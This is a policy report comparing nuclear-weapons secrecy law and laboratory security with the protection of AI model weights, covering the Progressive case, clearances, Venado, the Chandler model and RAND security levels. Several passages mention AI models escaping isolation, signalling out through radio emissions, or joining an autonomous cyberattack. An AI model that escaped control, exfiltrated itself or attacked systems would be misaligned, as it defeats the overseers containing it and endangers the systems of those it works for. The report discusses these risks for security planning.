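Most US government secrets become secret when an official decides that disclosing them would cause harm, but Restricted Data is secret without such a decision. The legal definition begins with "all data", so it covers a new idea about weapon design as soon as somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a classified document. Lawyers call such information "born classified". Goodale (1979), in *‘Born Classified’*, explained that the government has to show only that the information fits the definition and that the person disclosing it had the knowledge the law requires. It does not have to show that anyone classified the information or took it from a government office.

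Under *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, section 2162 of title 42 of the US Code, information stops being Restricted Data when the Department of Energy decides that publishing it would pose no "undue risk to the common defense and security". The section also requires the department to continuously review what could be released.

The rule can apply to private inventions. In 2001 the department classified SILEX, a method an Australian company had developed for enriching uranium with lasers, and the company continued its work under the restrictions. The Act does not cover the weights of an ordinary AI model, however valuable or dangerous. But if a commercial model worked out a correct nuclear weapon design by itself, the design would arguably be Restricted Data.

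### The Progressive case

In February 1979 the magazine The Progressive sent the Department of Energy an article by freelance writer Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works, and asked officials to check its accuracy. They concluded that a significant part of it was Secret Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, arguing that Morland had used only public information, and the government sued.

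Judge Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, accepted that some of the material was already public but found that the article explained vital concepts that no public source described correctly. He wrote that it could help a medium-sized nation build a hydrogen bomb sooner, although it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide because a country would still need advanced industry and skilled scientists.

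The judge's main argument was that wrongly letting the magazine publish would be the more serious mistake, because it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Wrongly stopping it would damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that error. He also distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that the Supreme Court had allowed newspapers to publish. One reason was that a specific law covered Morland's subject. He proposed that a panel of weapons scientists and journalists mediate, but the proposal failed and he issued the injunction.

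The injunction did not keep the secret for long. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the magazine soon asked the judge to lift it, arguing that the key concepts were already public. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union had found a weapons report on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. According to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, other newspapers then published the information, the government gave up, and the article appeared in November 1979. *The H-Bomb Case* puts the censorship at six months and nineteen days. No higher court decided whether the injunction was constitutional.

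The government had delayed one publisher, but it couldn't stop everyone else who could work out the same ideas. A secrecy law for AI would have the same difficulty with training methods, which other researchers may discover independently. It would have less difficulty with weights, because separately trained models have different weights, so anyone else who has a particular model's weights must have copied them. But if a thief posted the file online, a court order would do little to stop it from spreading, as in 1979.

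### Clearances and hiring

Federal investigators vetting applicants for a Q clearance can consult criminal records and intelligence files, and lying on the application form is a crime. Applicants who are refused have little recourse. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an outside board could not review the merits of a clearance decision.

An AI company can hire a firm to check an applicant's identity, degrees and previous jobs if the applicant agrees in writing. California, where many AI companies are based, makes most employers wait until they have made a conditional offer before asking about criminal convictions. No company can search the government's intelligence files. In a stock-market filing quoted in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic says that people seeking jobs under false identities have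 targeted it, and warns that states and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. A private check can expose a false identity but is unlikely to reveal that a foreign service is threatening an employee's family.

Companies also have less freedom to hire by nationality. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act stops most of them from preferring citizens to refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents, unless a law, an executive order or a government contract requires citizenship. Sandia can therefore insist on citizens for cleared jobs, while an AI company with no such contract generally can't. The company may lawfully exclude many foreign researchers by declining to sponsor work visas, but it may not refuse a permanent resident because she was born in China.

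### Polygraphs

The government can give polygraph tests to employees of the weapons laboratories' contractors, as it did to Wen Ho Lee. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prohibits most private employers from requiring or requesting one. A company investigating a particular loss, such as a theft or industrial espionage, may ask an employee to take a test if it reasonably suspects the employee, who must also have had access to the missing property. It must explain the grounds for its suspicion in writing at least 48 hours beforehand, and it can't dismiss someone on the result alone. California also prohibits employers from making a test a condition of employment.

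Companies probably lose little by this. In 2003 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, considered a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that included ten spies. A polygraph test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. An employer would have to investigate about 200 people for each spy it caught, a worse ratio than in the example of NADIR's weekly alerts. Specialists also disagreed about Lee's polygraph result.

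### Secrecy agreements and departing staff

People with clearances sign a lifelong agreement that the government can enforce in court. In 1980, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could take former CIA officer Frank Snepp's earnings from a book he had published without submitting it for review, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information.

A confidentiality agreement at an AI company can also last as long as the information remains a trade secret. If an employee breaks it, the company can sue for damages or ask a judge to forbid further disclosure. But the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects employees who reveal a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. And California refuses to enforce nearly all agreements that would stop someone from joining a competitor.

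This last restriction may be the most important for AI. A physicist who leaves Los Alamos can't lawfully design weapons for anyone else, so few employers would pay for what she knows. An AI researcher can join a rival the next week. She may not take files or disclose trade secrets, but her old employer would struggle to prove which of her ideas came from its confidential work rather than from her general skill.

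### Criminal law

The Atomic Energy Act creates its own crimes, in sections 2274 to 2277 of title 42. Prosecutors can also use section 793 of title 18, the part of the Espionage Act under which Lee pleaded guilty. For a private company's secrets, they have the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, in sections 1831 and 1832 of title 18.

| Section | Conduct | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| 2274(a) | Passing on Restricted Data with intent to harm the US or help a foreign nation | Life |
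| 2274(b) | Passing it on with reason to believe that someone will use it in that way | 10 years |
| 2275 | Acquiring it with the same intent as in 2274(a) | Life |
| 2276 | Removing, altering or destroying it with that intent | Life |
| 2277 | Knowing disclosure to an unauthorised person by an employee or contractor | None (fine only) |
| 793 | Unlawfully passing on, keeping or losing national defence information | 10 years |
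| 1831 | Stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government | 15 years |
| 1832 | Stealing a trade secret for someone else's commercial benefit | 10 years |

AI companies have more protection under criminal law than people sometimes suppose, since stealing their trade secrets can already bring ten or fifteen years in prison. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for copying confidential files about the company's AI computing systems.

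The larger difference is in what each law covers. A trade secret is legally protected only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that left its weights on a badly secured server could weaken its own case. A competitor who discovers the same method independently, or works it out by studying a product, commits no offence. Independent discovery was no defence for Morland under the Atomic Energy Act.

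Section 793 refers, without mentioning classification, to information relating to the national defence. Courts have generally taken this to mean information that the government itself keeps secret. A company's own weights would probably fall outside the section unless they were part of secret government work, though nobody seems to have tested this in court.

### Fines, guards and money

Section 2282b and the Energy Department's regulations in 10 CFR 824 allow the government to fine a laboratory's contractor for breaking security rules, as it did after the flash-drive case. An AI company can write similar payments into its contracts with data-centre operators and equipment suppliers, but courts will enforce them only if they roughly match the likely loss and are not simply a punishment. The company can also tie its executives' bonuses to security, much as NNSA grades its contractors. Since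 January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required large AI developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But each company writes its own framework, whereas the Energy Department sets the rules for its contractors.

The Atomic Energy Act lets the Department of Energy authorise contractors' guards to carry firearms and make arrests. AI companies can hire licensed armed guards, but these guards have only slightly more authority than any other citizen and may not jam or shoot down a drone over the building. Congress has expanded private guards' powers before, in 2005, when it allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to let guards at commercial nuclear sites carry weapons that state law would otherwise ban. Guards are the easiest protection to buy, and none of the known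 losses at Los Alamos happened because somebody fought their way in.

Public funding may matter more, because an AI company has to justify its security spending to investors while its rivals spend the same amount on chips.

### Hiring former spies

The weapons laboratories have counterintelligence staff to detect foreign spies, and they can call on the FBI. AI companies are now recruiting from the same professions. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, cites workforce data showing that Anthropic had hired 33 people for this work by mid-November 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine. Most salaries in the field are between $200,000 and $500,000, so Anthropic's 2026 recruits probably cost it $7 million to $17 million a year. Constantin adds that OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the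 FBI, and that Meta keeps its most advanced AI group in a building other employees can't enter.

In October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. Researchers interviewed for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) said AI companies needed tighter limits on what employees can access.

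Former officers bring their experience to a company, but they can no longer get a warrant to tap a telephone or read what an intelligence agency has intercepted, so they may depend on the government to tell them about the most capable spies. A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, may improve this. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence leads the task force, which plans a system for AI companies to report hacks and other breaches. It is less clear how much intelligence the companies would receive in return. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House accord that preceded the task force, which six AI companies signed, is voluntary.

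### Export controls on weights

Export controls could give the government some authority over weights without making them classified. In January 2025 the Commerce Department introduced a licence requirement for exporting the unpublished weights of the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Four months later, before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule and intended to repeal it.

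Two bills from early 2025 would have restricted AI exports to China, but Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) recorded in January 2026 that neither had advanced past introduction. The US was therefore enforcing no export controls specific to model weights at that time, although its general rules on embargoed countries and foreign military users still applied.

A new export control on model weights could restrict who may work on them in a company's own US offices. Unless a rule makes an exception, US export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country. An engineer from China might therefore need a licence to work on the weights in San Francisco.

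### Classified government contracts

A company could gain some of the laboratories' powers by doing classified work for the government. It would need an agency to sponsor it for a facility clearance. Its staff could then apply for clearances, and the government could give some of them polygraph tests. The company could also lawfully reserve the cleared jobs for US citizens.

These powers would cover the government's secrets but not necessarily the company's. Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. A commercial model does not meet that test merely because the Pentagon buys it. If the government commissioned a model, it could classify the weights, but the company could then no longer sell that model to ordinary customers.

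The contracts might still help indirectly, since a company that builds a secure site for government work learns how to build another for itself. Government buyers can also demand better security without classifying anything. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that the 2026 defence authorisation act covers how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. The act also directs the Pentagon to set security requirements for its AI suppliers.

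### New legislation

Congress could instead write a law specifically for AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals that were before Congress in December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and could limit how fast a model's abilities grow.

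These bills would mostly add obligations for developers. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, their main provisions cover testing, release and liability, and do not offer companies clearances or new penalties for theft. The bills could make isolation harder, because more outsiders would need access to unreleased models. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would work for the government, which could investigate them first. The other two bills rely on independent organisations, whose staff might have had only a private background check. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, but the Super Intelligence Force has told developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

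An earlier House draft, from June 2026, dealt more directly with theft. It would make large developers explain how they secure unpublished weights, as California already does. Roll Call reported that breaking the draft's safety requirements could bring fines of up to $1 million a day, ten times the daily maximum in the 2007 order to Los Alamos. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* adds that the draft calls for studies of weight security and would let companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust worries. The draft would add federal penalties like those the lab contractors face and give AI companies a little of the support those contractors receive.

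Above all, AI companies lack a way to learn whether the government has worrying information about a job candidate. Congress could provide one without making AI research secret. Nuclear plant operators already send the FBI the fingerprints of workers who have unescorted access, and the FBI also screens people who handle certain dangerous germs and toxins, including those at private laboratories. A similar law for AI could cover the few dozen or few hundred people who can copy a leading model's weights. Like a Q clearance, this screening would miss a spy with a clean record.

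### Partial nationalisation

The government could also buy a training cluster and the model on it, then pay the company to run them. The weapons laboratories already operate this way, and the arrangement would bring nearly all of their powers with it. It would be expensive, because the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes. The company would also lose control of its most valuable product.

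Buying a minority share would achieve much less. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, but owning shares does not make a company's files government information. Officials would need to control the model itself before they could classify it.

### Objections to government-backed secrecy

A citizens-only rule would do the most damage if it applied to existing staff. Foreign researchers who had to leave would take years of knowledge with them, perhaps to a laboratory in China, so the rule might cause some of the losses it was meant to prevent. Applying the rule only to people who can copy the weights would avoid most of this harm.

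Officials could also classify too much. A definition as broad as the one for nuclear weapons, covering "all data" on the design of advanced AI, would include university courses and most published research. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), from the US House of Representatives, examined the same concern for private inventions, atomic data and cryptography. Cryptography is the best argument for caution, because some officials wanted to restrict academic work on it in the 1970s, and the methods that academics published anyway later protected online shopping and banking. A law limited to the weights of the largest models would carry much less of this risk, but it would leave training methods protected only by trade-secret law.

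Secrecy can also hide failures. In September 2026 the advocacy group ARI (2026) and other organisations told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models can do. Their letter cited whistleblowers, who could face prison if their accounts contained classified information.

Access for cleared inspectors and congressional committees would give some protection. Supporters of secrecy can argue that these overseers would still see everything, as GAO's auditors did at Los Alamos, but the public learned little about the classified network there after 2009. In the Progressive case, the judge could find no plausible reason why citizens needed the technical details of a hydrogen bomb to debate nuclear policy. Voters likewise don't need a model's weights to debate AI, but they do need to know about dangerous test results, accidents and thefts.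 A secrecy law could offer better protection by requiring companies to publish these, so that nobody could classify them to avoid embarrassment.

### Losses despite these powers

Clearances, guards and the threat of life imprisonment did not stop Lee from copying his files or Jessica Quintana from taking hers home. The laboratories had the same protections when, according to the Congressional Research Service, China allegedly obtained data on the neutron bomb from Livermore in the late 1970s or early 1980s. The suspected scientist lost his job after a two-year investigation, but prosecutors never had enough evidence to charge him.

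Another scientist, Peter Lee, admitted in 1997 that on a trip in 1985 he had told Chinese nuclear scientists about his classified work at Los Alamos. He received a year in a halfway house. Prosecutors did not charge him with espionage, partly because the department had since declassified the laser information he had disclosed. The prospect of severe punishment did not stop the disclosure or bring it to light quickly.

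The government also releases secrets by accident. Since October 2000, the Energy Secretary has had to tell Congress every quarter whether anyone has found Restricted Data in certain declassified files, according to the National Archives' *Atomic Energy Defense Provisions*.

These cases suggest that an AI company shouldn't wait for legal powers like these before limiting who can copy its weights. Disabling ports or requiring a second approver needs no act of Congress and would have stopped some of the losses at Los Alamos. The cases don't prove that the powers are useless, because nobody can count the people kept out by background checks or deterred by the threat of prison.

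Counterintelligence staff can themselves be a security risk. In April 2003, a counterintelligence official at Livermore resigned the day after the arrest of Katrina Leung, an FBI informant suspected of working for China. He had been in a relationship with her until 1999. Earlier in his career, he had worked at the FBI, where he led the investigation into the neutron-bomb case. Livermore said it had no information that any of its secrets had been compromised, and prosecutors never charged Leung with espionage. But the laboratory had hired him without learning of the relationship, and the AI companies now recruiting former intelligence officers could make the same mistake.

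## Venado and the three-laboratory model: AI on classified machines

AI companies lack most of the weapons laboratories' legal powers, but in 2025 OpenAI delivered a copy of its o3 model to Los Alamos, which runs it on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have also trained a language model together without pooling their data. The public record shows that a finished commercial model can run in isolation, but not that anyone has trained a leading model that way.

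### From open science to weapons work

HPE delivered Venado in March 2024, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The machine has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper superchips, each of which combines a general-purpose processor with a graphics processor suited to AI, and 920 superchips without graphics processors. El Capitan has more than 17 times as many accelerators. Joshua Keating, a journalist who visited Los Alamos in January 2026, puts Venado's speed at about 10 exaflops in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. That figure must refer to the less precise arithmetic that AI models can tolerate, so it does not mean that Venado is five times as fast as El Capitan. Venado was 19th in August 2025 in the usual ranking, which measures high-precision arithmetic.

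Like El Capitan, Venado began on an open network, where researchers used it to study materials, disease treatments and the electricity grid. On 30 January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's newest reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and move the machine to a classified network, where all three weapons laboratories would share it. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) adds that the company would work with Microsoft to install o1 or another model from the same series.

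The exact date of the move is uncertain. On 28 August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado had moved "earlier this year" and was running o3. Vox dates the move to August and says scientists had already used the model for a wide range of research by then. Both accounts could be right if the move happened early that month.

The move cut off several research projects, which is a large part of why Los Alamos ordered two new machines, Mission for weapons work and Vision for open science. Vox expected both in the summer of 2026, but Nvidia now expects them to be operational in 2027. Livermore avoided a similar gap by running Tuolumne, its smaller open machine, alongside El Capitan.

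### Locked briefcases

In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing o3's weights, according to Vox. Keating did not witness the delivery, and neither OpenAI nor the laboratory seems to have published its own account. Armed guards protect drives from theft in transit, but more important details are not public: whether OpenAI encrypted the files, who held the key, and what happened to the drives afterwards.

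Scientists at the three laboratories question the model from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT, and don't need to open the weight files. The administrators who maintain Venado probably can open them, unless the laboratory keeps the files encrypted whenever the model is not running. There is no public account of who has that access or whether OpenAI's staff can inspect the copy on Venado.

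OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review" of nuclear uses, with safety advice from its researchers who hold security clearances. It cannot monitor this copy over the internet, as it can its commercial service, so its cleared staff would have to visit the laboratories or rely on what the laboratories tell them.

The arrangement makes distillation, the copying of a model's behaviour from its answers, much harder, because the answers also stay on the classified network unless a user gets them past reviewers or smuggles them out. This protection works only for customers who are behind the air gap.

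OpenAI also took on a new risk of theft, because insiders at Los Alamos have copied secret files before. The added risk was probably small for o3, since OpenAI also had to keep the weights on the servers it used for public customers. For an unreleased model, a copy at a customer's site could be the easiest one to steal.

### What the laboratories use it for

Los Alamos National Laboratory lists plutonium ageing and protection against biological threats among the planned uses. NNSA's acting head at the time, Teresa Robbins, said the agency was already using its computers for AI that analyses diagnostic data, improves the design of experiments and helps run facilities. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, told Vox that AI might help find an explosive that would not go off if dropped, or make weapon parts cheaper to manufacture.

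These are mostly plans and hopes, and they mix different kinds of AI. A language model such as o3 can write code, summarise documents and suggest experiments, but the physics codes calculate how a warhead explodes. Ahrens and colleagues describe another kind of AI, a surrogate model, which learns from the results of many simulations and predicts new ones up to 1,000 times faster, with some loss of accuracy.

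The best public evidence that the isolated copy is useful comes from Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos. He told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". This shows that a chatbot without internet access can be popular with scientists. It doesn't show how much better or faster their research became, and the results that might show this are classified.

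### How far the classified copy lags

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, only about a month before the copy reached Los Alamos. Vox's article still named o3 a year later. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science*, from 2026, mentions only "advanced reasoning models" on Venado, and no public source identifies a newer model there.

Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that government employees who work with unclassified information had GPT-5.6 by August 2026. They use it through a version of ChatGPT that has passed the government's security review for cloud services. If Venado was still running o3 then, its users were 16 months behind. OpenAI may have delivered an update without announcing it, so 16 months is the largest plausible gap at that date.

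The air gap alone can't explain a long lag, since OpenAI could send another briefcase in a day, but testing takes longer. One of the GPT-5.6 models had been involved in an autonomous cyberattack weeks before the government release, so the laboratories would have had good reason to examine it first. A newer model may also need more memory or different software than a machine from 2024 provides.

Updates are easier on unclassified systems. In May 2024, Sandia gave its staff a separate copy of ChatGPT in Microsoft's Azure cloud for sensitive but unclassified questions, Sandia Lab News reported. Unlike the laboratories, a company that trained its own models in isolation would already have its newest model inside, and its outside users would have to wait for it.

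Starlight, the first part of a newer classified machine called Mission, is due at Los Alamos in late 2026 and uses Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The three laboratories will also share the complete machine, which Los Alamos's *Mission newsletter* (2026) describes as the first system designed for work that combines simulation, AI and data analysis.

### Chandler, one model from three laboratories

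Commercial language models often give poor answers to questions about nuclear weapons work because the companies that trained them never had access to the laboratories' data. Each laboratory also has data it can't easily share with the other two. In December 2025 the three announced a prototype that might solve both problems. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* describes a year-long pilot project, led by Sandia, that produced a language model named Chandler after an Arizona city that symbolises a midpoint between the laboratories.

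The project used federated learning, a method of training one model on data that stays in several places. Nvidia's NVFlare, a free program, coordinated the sites, while Torchtitan, a software library from Meta, did the training at each one. Staff first agreed on how to process their data so that Torchtitan could read it. They then opened connections between the laboratories and started the programs that would exchange weights. One round of training works like this:

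1. All three laboratories start with identical copies of the model.
2. Each laboratory trains its copy on its own data for one epoch, which normally means one complete pass through the data. The copies now differ, because they have learned from different material.
3. Each laboratory sends out its updated weights but keeps its data.
4. NVFlare averages the three versions of every weight. If a weight started at 0.50 and ended at 0.53 at Sandia, 0.47 at Los Alamos and 0.56 at Livermore, its new value is 0.52.
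5. Each laboratory receives the averaged weights and uses them to start the next epoch.

This simple average counts every laboratory equally. Many federated systems instead multiply each site's weights by its share of the total data, so a site with half the data has half the influence. Sandia Lab News does not specify which version the project used. After the last round, researchers tested the quality of the model's output.

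The method needs little communication between the laboratories. A model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes. A link that carries 3 gigabits per second could send a copy in about 43 seconds, and the laboratories would need to send one in each direction only once per epoch. Processors in a single cluster usually combine their results after every small batch of data, perhaps thousands of times per epoch, which would be much slower over connections between New Mexico and California.

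Training copies separately and then averaging them may produce a worse model. The copies drift further apart the longer they train separately, and the average of three good models is not always a good model. A fair test would compare Chandler with a model of the same size trained on all the data in one place. The laboratories have not published such a comparison, and the data restrictions that led to the project would make it hard to carry out.

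### What the pilot leaves unknown

Neither the size of Chandler nor the amount of data is public. Sandia Lab News does not report that the pilot used classified data. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing for the NNSA programme that funded the project, said that the agency "is going to need" a lasting ability to train and retrain models on classified data, which suggests that the pilot may not have used any.

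The project's use of El Capitan doesn't show whether its data was classified. Researchers showed that Torchtitan ran well there, but El Capitan was on an open network until March 2025 and on a classified one afterwards, and the pilot probably overlapped with both periods. Classified machines can also process unclassified data.

Federated learning protects the data better than it protects the weights. Every laboratory receives a complete copy of the combined model after each round, so a thief could steal the weights from any of the three sites. This tradeoff suits the weapons laboratories, whose main secret is the data, but an AI company whose main secret is the weights would usually be better off with fewer copies.

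The weights can also reveal some of the data, because language models sometimes memorise passages and repeat them. The laboratories' computing executives had to sign a memorandum before the sites could share weights, and researchers are still working on ways to stop the model from reproducing passages from its training data. If a laboratory trained a model on secret documents, the cautious course would be to treat the weights as secret too.

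A model that memorises its training data could also break the need-to-know rule inside the classified network. In their 2023 strategy, Ahrens and colleagues planned to adapt existing models to classified data in fiscal 2024 and produce an assistant to help newly hired weapons designers learn from earlier work. Such an assistant could answer a question by combining documents from programmes the user had no permission to see. According to Vox, Los Alamos still keeps some of its most sensitive nuclear data on magnetic tapes, off any accessible network. Training an assistant on those tapes would partly undo that precaution. The laboratory could train separate models for separate groups, or train one model on general material and let it look up only the documents each user may read.

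### Running a model is much easier than training one

Los Alamos has shown that it can run a finished commercial model in isolation. The model's files go in once, and the machine then only has to process queries. A company would face few technical obstacles to doing the same for its own staff, but it would still have to control who can access the files.

The laboratories could probably also train a modest model on a classified machine, and they may have done so already. Los Alamos National Laboratory reported in 2025 that its researchers had developed an AI model for materials and hoped to extend it into something like "a ChatGPT for science". Chandler shows that the three laboratories can train a language model together. However, there is no public account of a language model trained on classified data inside a classified network that reports how well the model worked.

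No weapons laboratory has publicly trained a frontier model, meaning one that matches the best commercial models of its time. Venado is too small to do this quickly. The Commerce Department's abandoned 2025 export rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each of Venado's graphics processors can do about 10¹⁵ calculations per second at a precision common in training. If they all averaged 40 per cent of that speed, a run of that size would take about three years.

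El Capitan could finish the same run in a little over two months at the same efficiency. A classified machine therefore already exists that could train a model among the largest of early 2025. But weapons simulations would have to stop throughout the run, and a leading model in late 2026 needs more computing than this run would provide.

The final run is also only part of the work. Before that run, researchers try out many smaller models, prepare data and fix training methods that fail. Afterwards, they spend months improving and testing the result. OpenAI did all of this for o3 before the briefcases left its offices. Venado therefore provides almost no evidence about how much harder frontier research would be in isolation, which is the more important question for an AI company.

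### The Genesis Mission and other companies

In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to lead the Genesis Mission, a national programme to apply AI to science. Seven of its 26 published challenges concern nuclear weapons and security, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. One would use AI to search the results of old weapons tests and experiments, some of which survive only as handwritten notes or film. Another would automate parts of the X-ray experiments on mock weapons at Los Alamos. Others would help weapon designers and factories work more closely, so that new designs reach production sooner.

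Much of the programme is not about weapons. Horwath (2026) reported in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* that the two laboratories will lead 13 projects in areas such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI among its partners. These agreements do not put the companies' models on classified machines. OpenAI said in December 2025, for example, that its agreement sets up a way to share information and negotiate later projects. Of the four companies, only OpenAI is publicly confirmed to have a model on a weapons laboratory's classified supercomputer.

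Reflection AI, a start-up that builds open models, has a different arrangement with the Energy Department. It will supply models that the department can adapt to its own data, and will use the department's computers to do so, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). If the original weights are public, they don't have to be carried in a briefcase or protected from theft. A version that a laboratory has adapted to classified data would still need protection.

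Classified AI is also spreading beyond single supercomputers. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, built with Amazon, that is approved to process Secret Restricted Data for the whole weapons complex. It is the first cloud to receive such approval, and it will run the agency's first Genesis work. Administrator Brandon Williams said it would connect NNSA's laboratories, plants and sites. A shared system saves each site from building its own, but a mistake in its access rules could expose files to many more people than a similar mistake on Venado.

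### Do the partnerships widen the area open to attack?

The laboratories argue that they can't keep up without private companies. Ahrens and colleagues wrote in 2023 that outside investment in AI far exceeded what NNSA's computing programme could afford. Aric Hagberg, who leads computational sciences at Los Alamos, told Vox that for the first time on a really big scale "we find ourselves not in a leadership role". In return, the laboratories can offer resources including experimental facilities and data that no company has. The laboratories and companies making this case all benefit from the partnerships, but the investment gap is real, and a laboratory that refused commercial models would have to use weaker ones.

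*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, accepts many of these benefits but warns that the partnerships give attackers more targets. The weapons systems stay behind air gaps, but staff prepare data, train models and work with partners on unclassified computers around them, often under looser rules. An intruder looking for a company's trade secrets on one of these computers might also learn something about nuclear work. An attacker could also steal from a partner with poor security without attacking a laboratory. CSIS notes that a hacking group linked to China has used stolen access keys and cloud accounts in this way.

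CSIS also worries about escalation. If hackers seeking only commercial secrets broke into a system close to nuclear research, the government might think they were preparing to attack the weapons programme. Fear of a severe response could deter some states, but could also make a misunderstanding more dangerous.

The warning applies more strongly to shared data platforms than to Venado. The government's planned American Science Cloud would connect laboratories, universities and companies, and each connection could give an intruder a way in. OpenAI's weights were carried to Venado by hand, and the model can run without a connection to the company. CSIS recommends strict identity checks for the science cloud and keeping the most sensitive data at the laboratories, which would preserve much of this separation.

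A model inside the air gap could help an insider attack the network. In June 2026 an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had found weaknesses in highly secure government systems within hours, during a test with intelligence agencies. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, adds that finding the weaknesses did not mean the model could exploit them that quickly. Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim, telling a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The official's narrower account is safer to rely on. Neither the official nor Warner said that the test included the weapons laboratories.

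The lag on Venado has one advantage, since an older model such as o3 is much less capable of hacking than newer ones. If Los Alamos installs a newer model, it could reduce the danger by denying the model direct access to other computers and logging users' prompts. It could also give its security staff the model first, so that they can find and fix weaknesses before other users can look for them.

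## Plans and first steps to isolate AI training at private companies

OpenAI finished training the models used on Venado before they were put on an isolated machine. In the autumn of 2026, the company also cut off its most advanced training from the live internet, mainly to stop the models from getting out. Older, much stricter plans aim to keep out the most capable spies. They borrow heavily from the rules for US classified facilities and give 2028 as the earliest that companies are likely to be ready to meet them.

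### RAND's five security levels

The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published at RAND in 2024. The report lists 38 ways to attack a model's weights and estimates which attackers could use each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-authored the report. The attacks range from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. The report then defines five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should stop.

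| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the leading cyber powers |
| 5 | Those powers' top-priority operations |

A level 5 attacker is comparable to 1,000 experts who have skills years ahead of anything public and spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation. Insider threats start at level 3, so a site with armed guards and an air gap can still fail against a level 3 threat, as Los Alamos did.

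Companies rarely say which level they meet. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, while the most advanced might be starting on level 4. RAND has since published a similar framework for research secrets, with five levels and a list of 44 ways to attack such secrets.

### A draft standard for the highest level

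Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of security engineers, data-centre operators and former officials working out how a company could reach level 5. The group published the first draft of its standard in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same NIST catalogue of controls that the weapons laboratories use for accreditation, and on the government's construction rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence.

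The rooms would have no wireless devices and, where safety codes allow, no windows. People would enter through two interlocking doors, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Racks that process the weights would need shielding that cuts the power of escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. A spy could learn secrets from those signals, and an advanced model might use them to send a message out.

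The company's computers would form two layers. The outer layer would be an air-gapped network for developing, training and using models internally. It could cover several buildings, including offices in a city such as San Francisco, if encrypted links joined them. Each link would need two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic.

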